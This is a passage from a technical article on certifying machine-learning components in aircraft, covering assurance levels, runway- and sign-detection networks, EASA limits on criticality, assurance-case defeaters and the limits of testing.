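| Guidance is wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| The monitoring function is lost | Major | Catastrophic |

Aviation assigns development assurance levels by the severity of a function's failure, from A for catastrophic effects to D for minor ones. Guidance and monitoring each need level C in the advisory system and level A in the autonomous one. For the autonomous system, Balduzzi and colleagues also require an independent cross-check against other sensors.

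Their monitor for unfamiliar images would not meet that requirement. It rejects an image when the estimated uncertainty is too high, so it relies on the networks it is meant to guard. At the chosen setting, it accepted 96.4% of real runway images, and 1.4% of the images it accepted showed something else. The team tested it on objects that an earlier stage had mistaken for runways, so those tests don't establish how it would respond to a dirty lens.

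During test flights in Florida in March 2021, the system temporarily lost the runway on two approaches. On another flight, its guidance was slightly off because the runway database contained wrong data. The monitoring that should have warned the crew did not exist yet. A database error could also pass a geometric check. For example, if the recorded runway is 10% too long and 10% too wide, the corners fit perfectly from a position 10% too far away.

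In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel make the same comparison for a hypothetical network that finds airport signs. Level D is enough if the network helps read signs aloud to a pilot who can still see them. The network needs level C if it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign and the pilot can override it, and level B or A if the aircraft is autonomous. They argue that the version that helps read signs aloud can meet the existing software standard at level D.

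The evidence for that version is modest. The network has to find 95% of signs. The developers used 500 synthetic images, about 150 of them for testing, plus about 50 real ones. Even if the network passed on all 150 test images, it could still fail on 2% of images in general. That may be acceptable for an aid that a pilot can ignore, but it is far from enough for an aircraft that steers by the signs.

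### How regulators limit criticality

Existing guidelines allow some parts of a system to have a lower assurance level if the parts are independent. SAE's ARP4754A, which covers the development of aircraft systems, allows this when two independently developed parts share a function and a catastrophe would occur only if both failed. One part then needs level A and the other can be as low as level C, or both can be at level B. A network at level C could contribute to an autonomous landing if a conventional guard at level A could prevent every catastrophe on its own.

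EASA's 2024 concept paper limits this approach. It excludes items at assurance levels A and B from learned components for now, and it does not allow a reduced assurance level for items inside such a component. An applicant therefore can't justify a lower level for a network by placing a monitor next to it in the same component.

The draft rules of November 2025 still limit the use of AI. EASA told Halldale that it would at first restrict the criticality of AI systems and bar safety-related ones from continuing to learn in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. In the same article, it says that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use and insists that people remain the sole decision-makers.

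A limit on criticality also keeps the required failure rates within reach of testing.

### Doubts in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to evidence through smaller claims. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend recording doubts about each step, which they call defeaters, as well as support for it. Engineers can refute a defeater with evidence, change the design or the claim to remove it, or accept it as a residual risk and explain why. The case is ready when no remaining doubt could plausibly change the decision.

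For the runway detector, one defeater would be "fog blinds the camera and the monitor together". Engineers could forbid use below a certain visibility and measure visibility with a separate instrument. Another would be "corner errors may be correlated", which stays open until someone collects failure data. Recording it prevents engineers from assuming, without evidence, that the layers are fully independent.

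Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss ways to weigh evidence by comparing how likely it would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. This comparison shows precisely what parameter coverage contributes to the case. Suppose a detector passes a test with one random image in each of the million cells, and that a sound detector would be certain to pass.

| Doubt about the detector | Test images that bear on it | Chance of passing if the doubt is justified | How many times likelier a pass is for a sound detector |
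|---|---|---|---|
| It fails on 0.1% of images in one combination of distance and roll intervals | 10,000 | 0.0045% | about 22,000 |
| It fails on 5% of images in one cell | 1 | 95% | 1.05 |
| It fails when the lens is dirty, and no test image shows this | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The test removes almost all doubt about distance and roll, very little about a single cell, and none about the dirty lens.

Cells that contain no data also introduce defeaters. When Balduzzi and colleagues divided three position parameters into ten intervals each, their training and validation data covered about 700 of the 1,000 resulting cells. The empty cells mostly represented situations too dangerous to fly for data collection. An assurance case has to explain either why the aircraft will never enter those situations or what protects it if it does.

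### Whether the layers hide an unmeasured core

Critics can object that layering only moves the unproven claim elsewhere. Butler and Finelli extended their argument about the limits of testing to redundant software versions, because no feasible experiment can confirm that the versions fail independently at the rates required of the most critical software. The pilot's reliability as a layer is also unmeasured. If unnoticed wrong guidance would cause a crash, and the system is allowed to give wrong guidance once in 100,000 hours, pilots must miss no more than one case in 10,000 to meet the target for catastrophic failures. The "major" classification relies on the pilot but includes no such limit.

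There is no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, lists coverage of the input space as one of many kinds of evidence, alongside valid data, robustness, formal analysis and traceable requirements. It does not specify how much evidence a component of a given criticality needs.

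Defenders reply that regulators have always approved aircraft parts that could not be tested exhaustively. A routine that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. Regulators approve such software because its developers follow a disciplined process, without requiring a measured failure rate. Airbus airliners have long used two kinds of flight-control computer with different hardware and software, although nobody has measured their joint failure rate down to one in a billion hours.

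The precedent supports using layers more strongly than it supports putting a network inside them. Engineers can trace each line of conventional code to a requirement and review it, so a disciplined process is evidence of the software's quality. Nobody can review a network's weights in this way, so the safety argument has to rely more on the conventional layers. It can do so for a detector that advises a pilot who sees the runway in clear daylight. In an autonomous landing in fog, the same loss of visibility affects the camera, the image monitor and any human observer, so nearly all the protection has to come from instruments that do not depend on a view of the runway.
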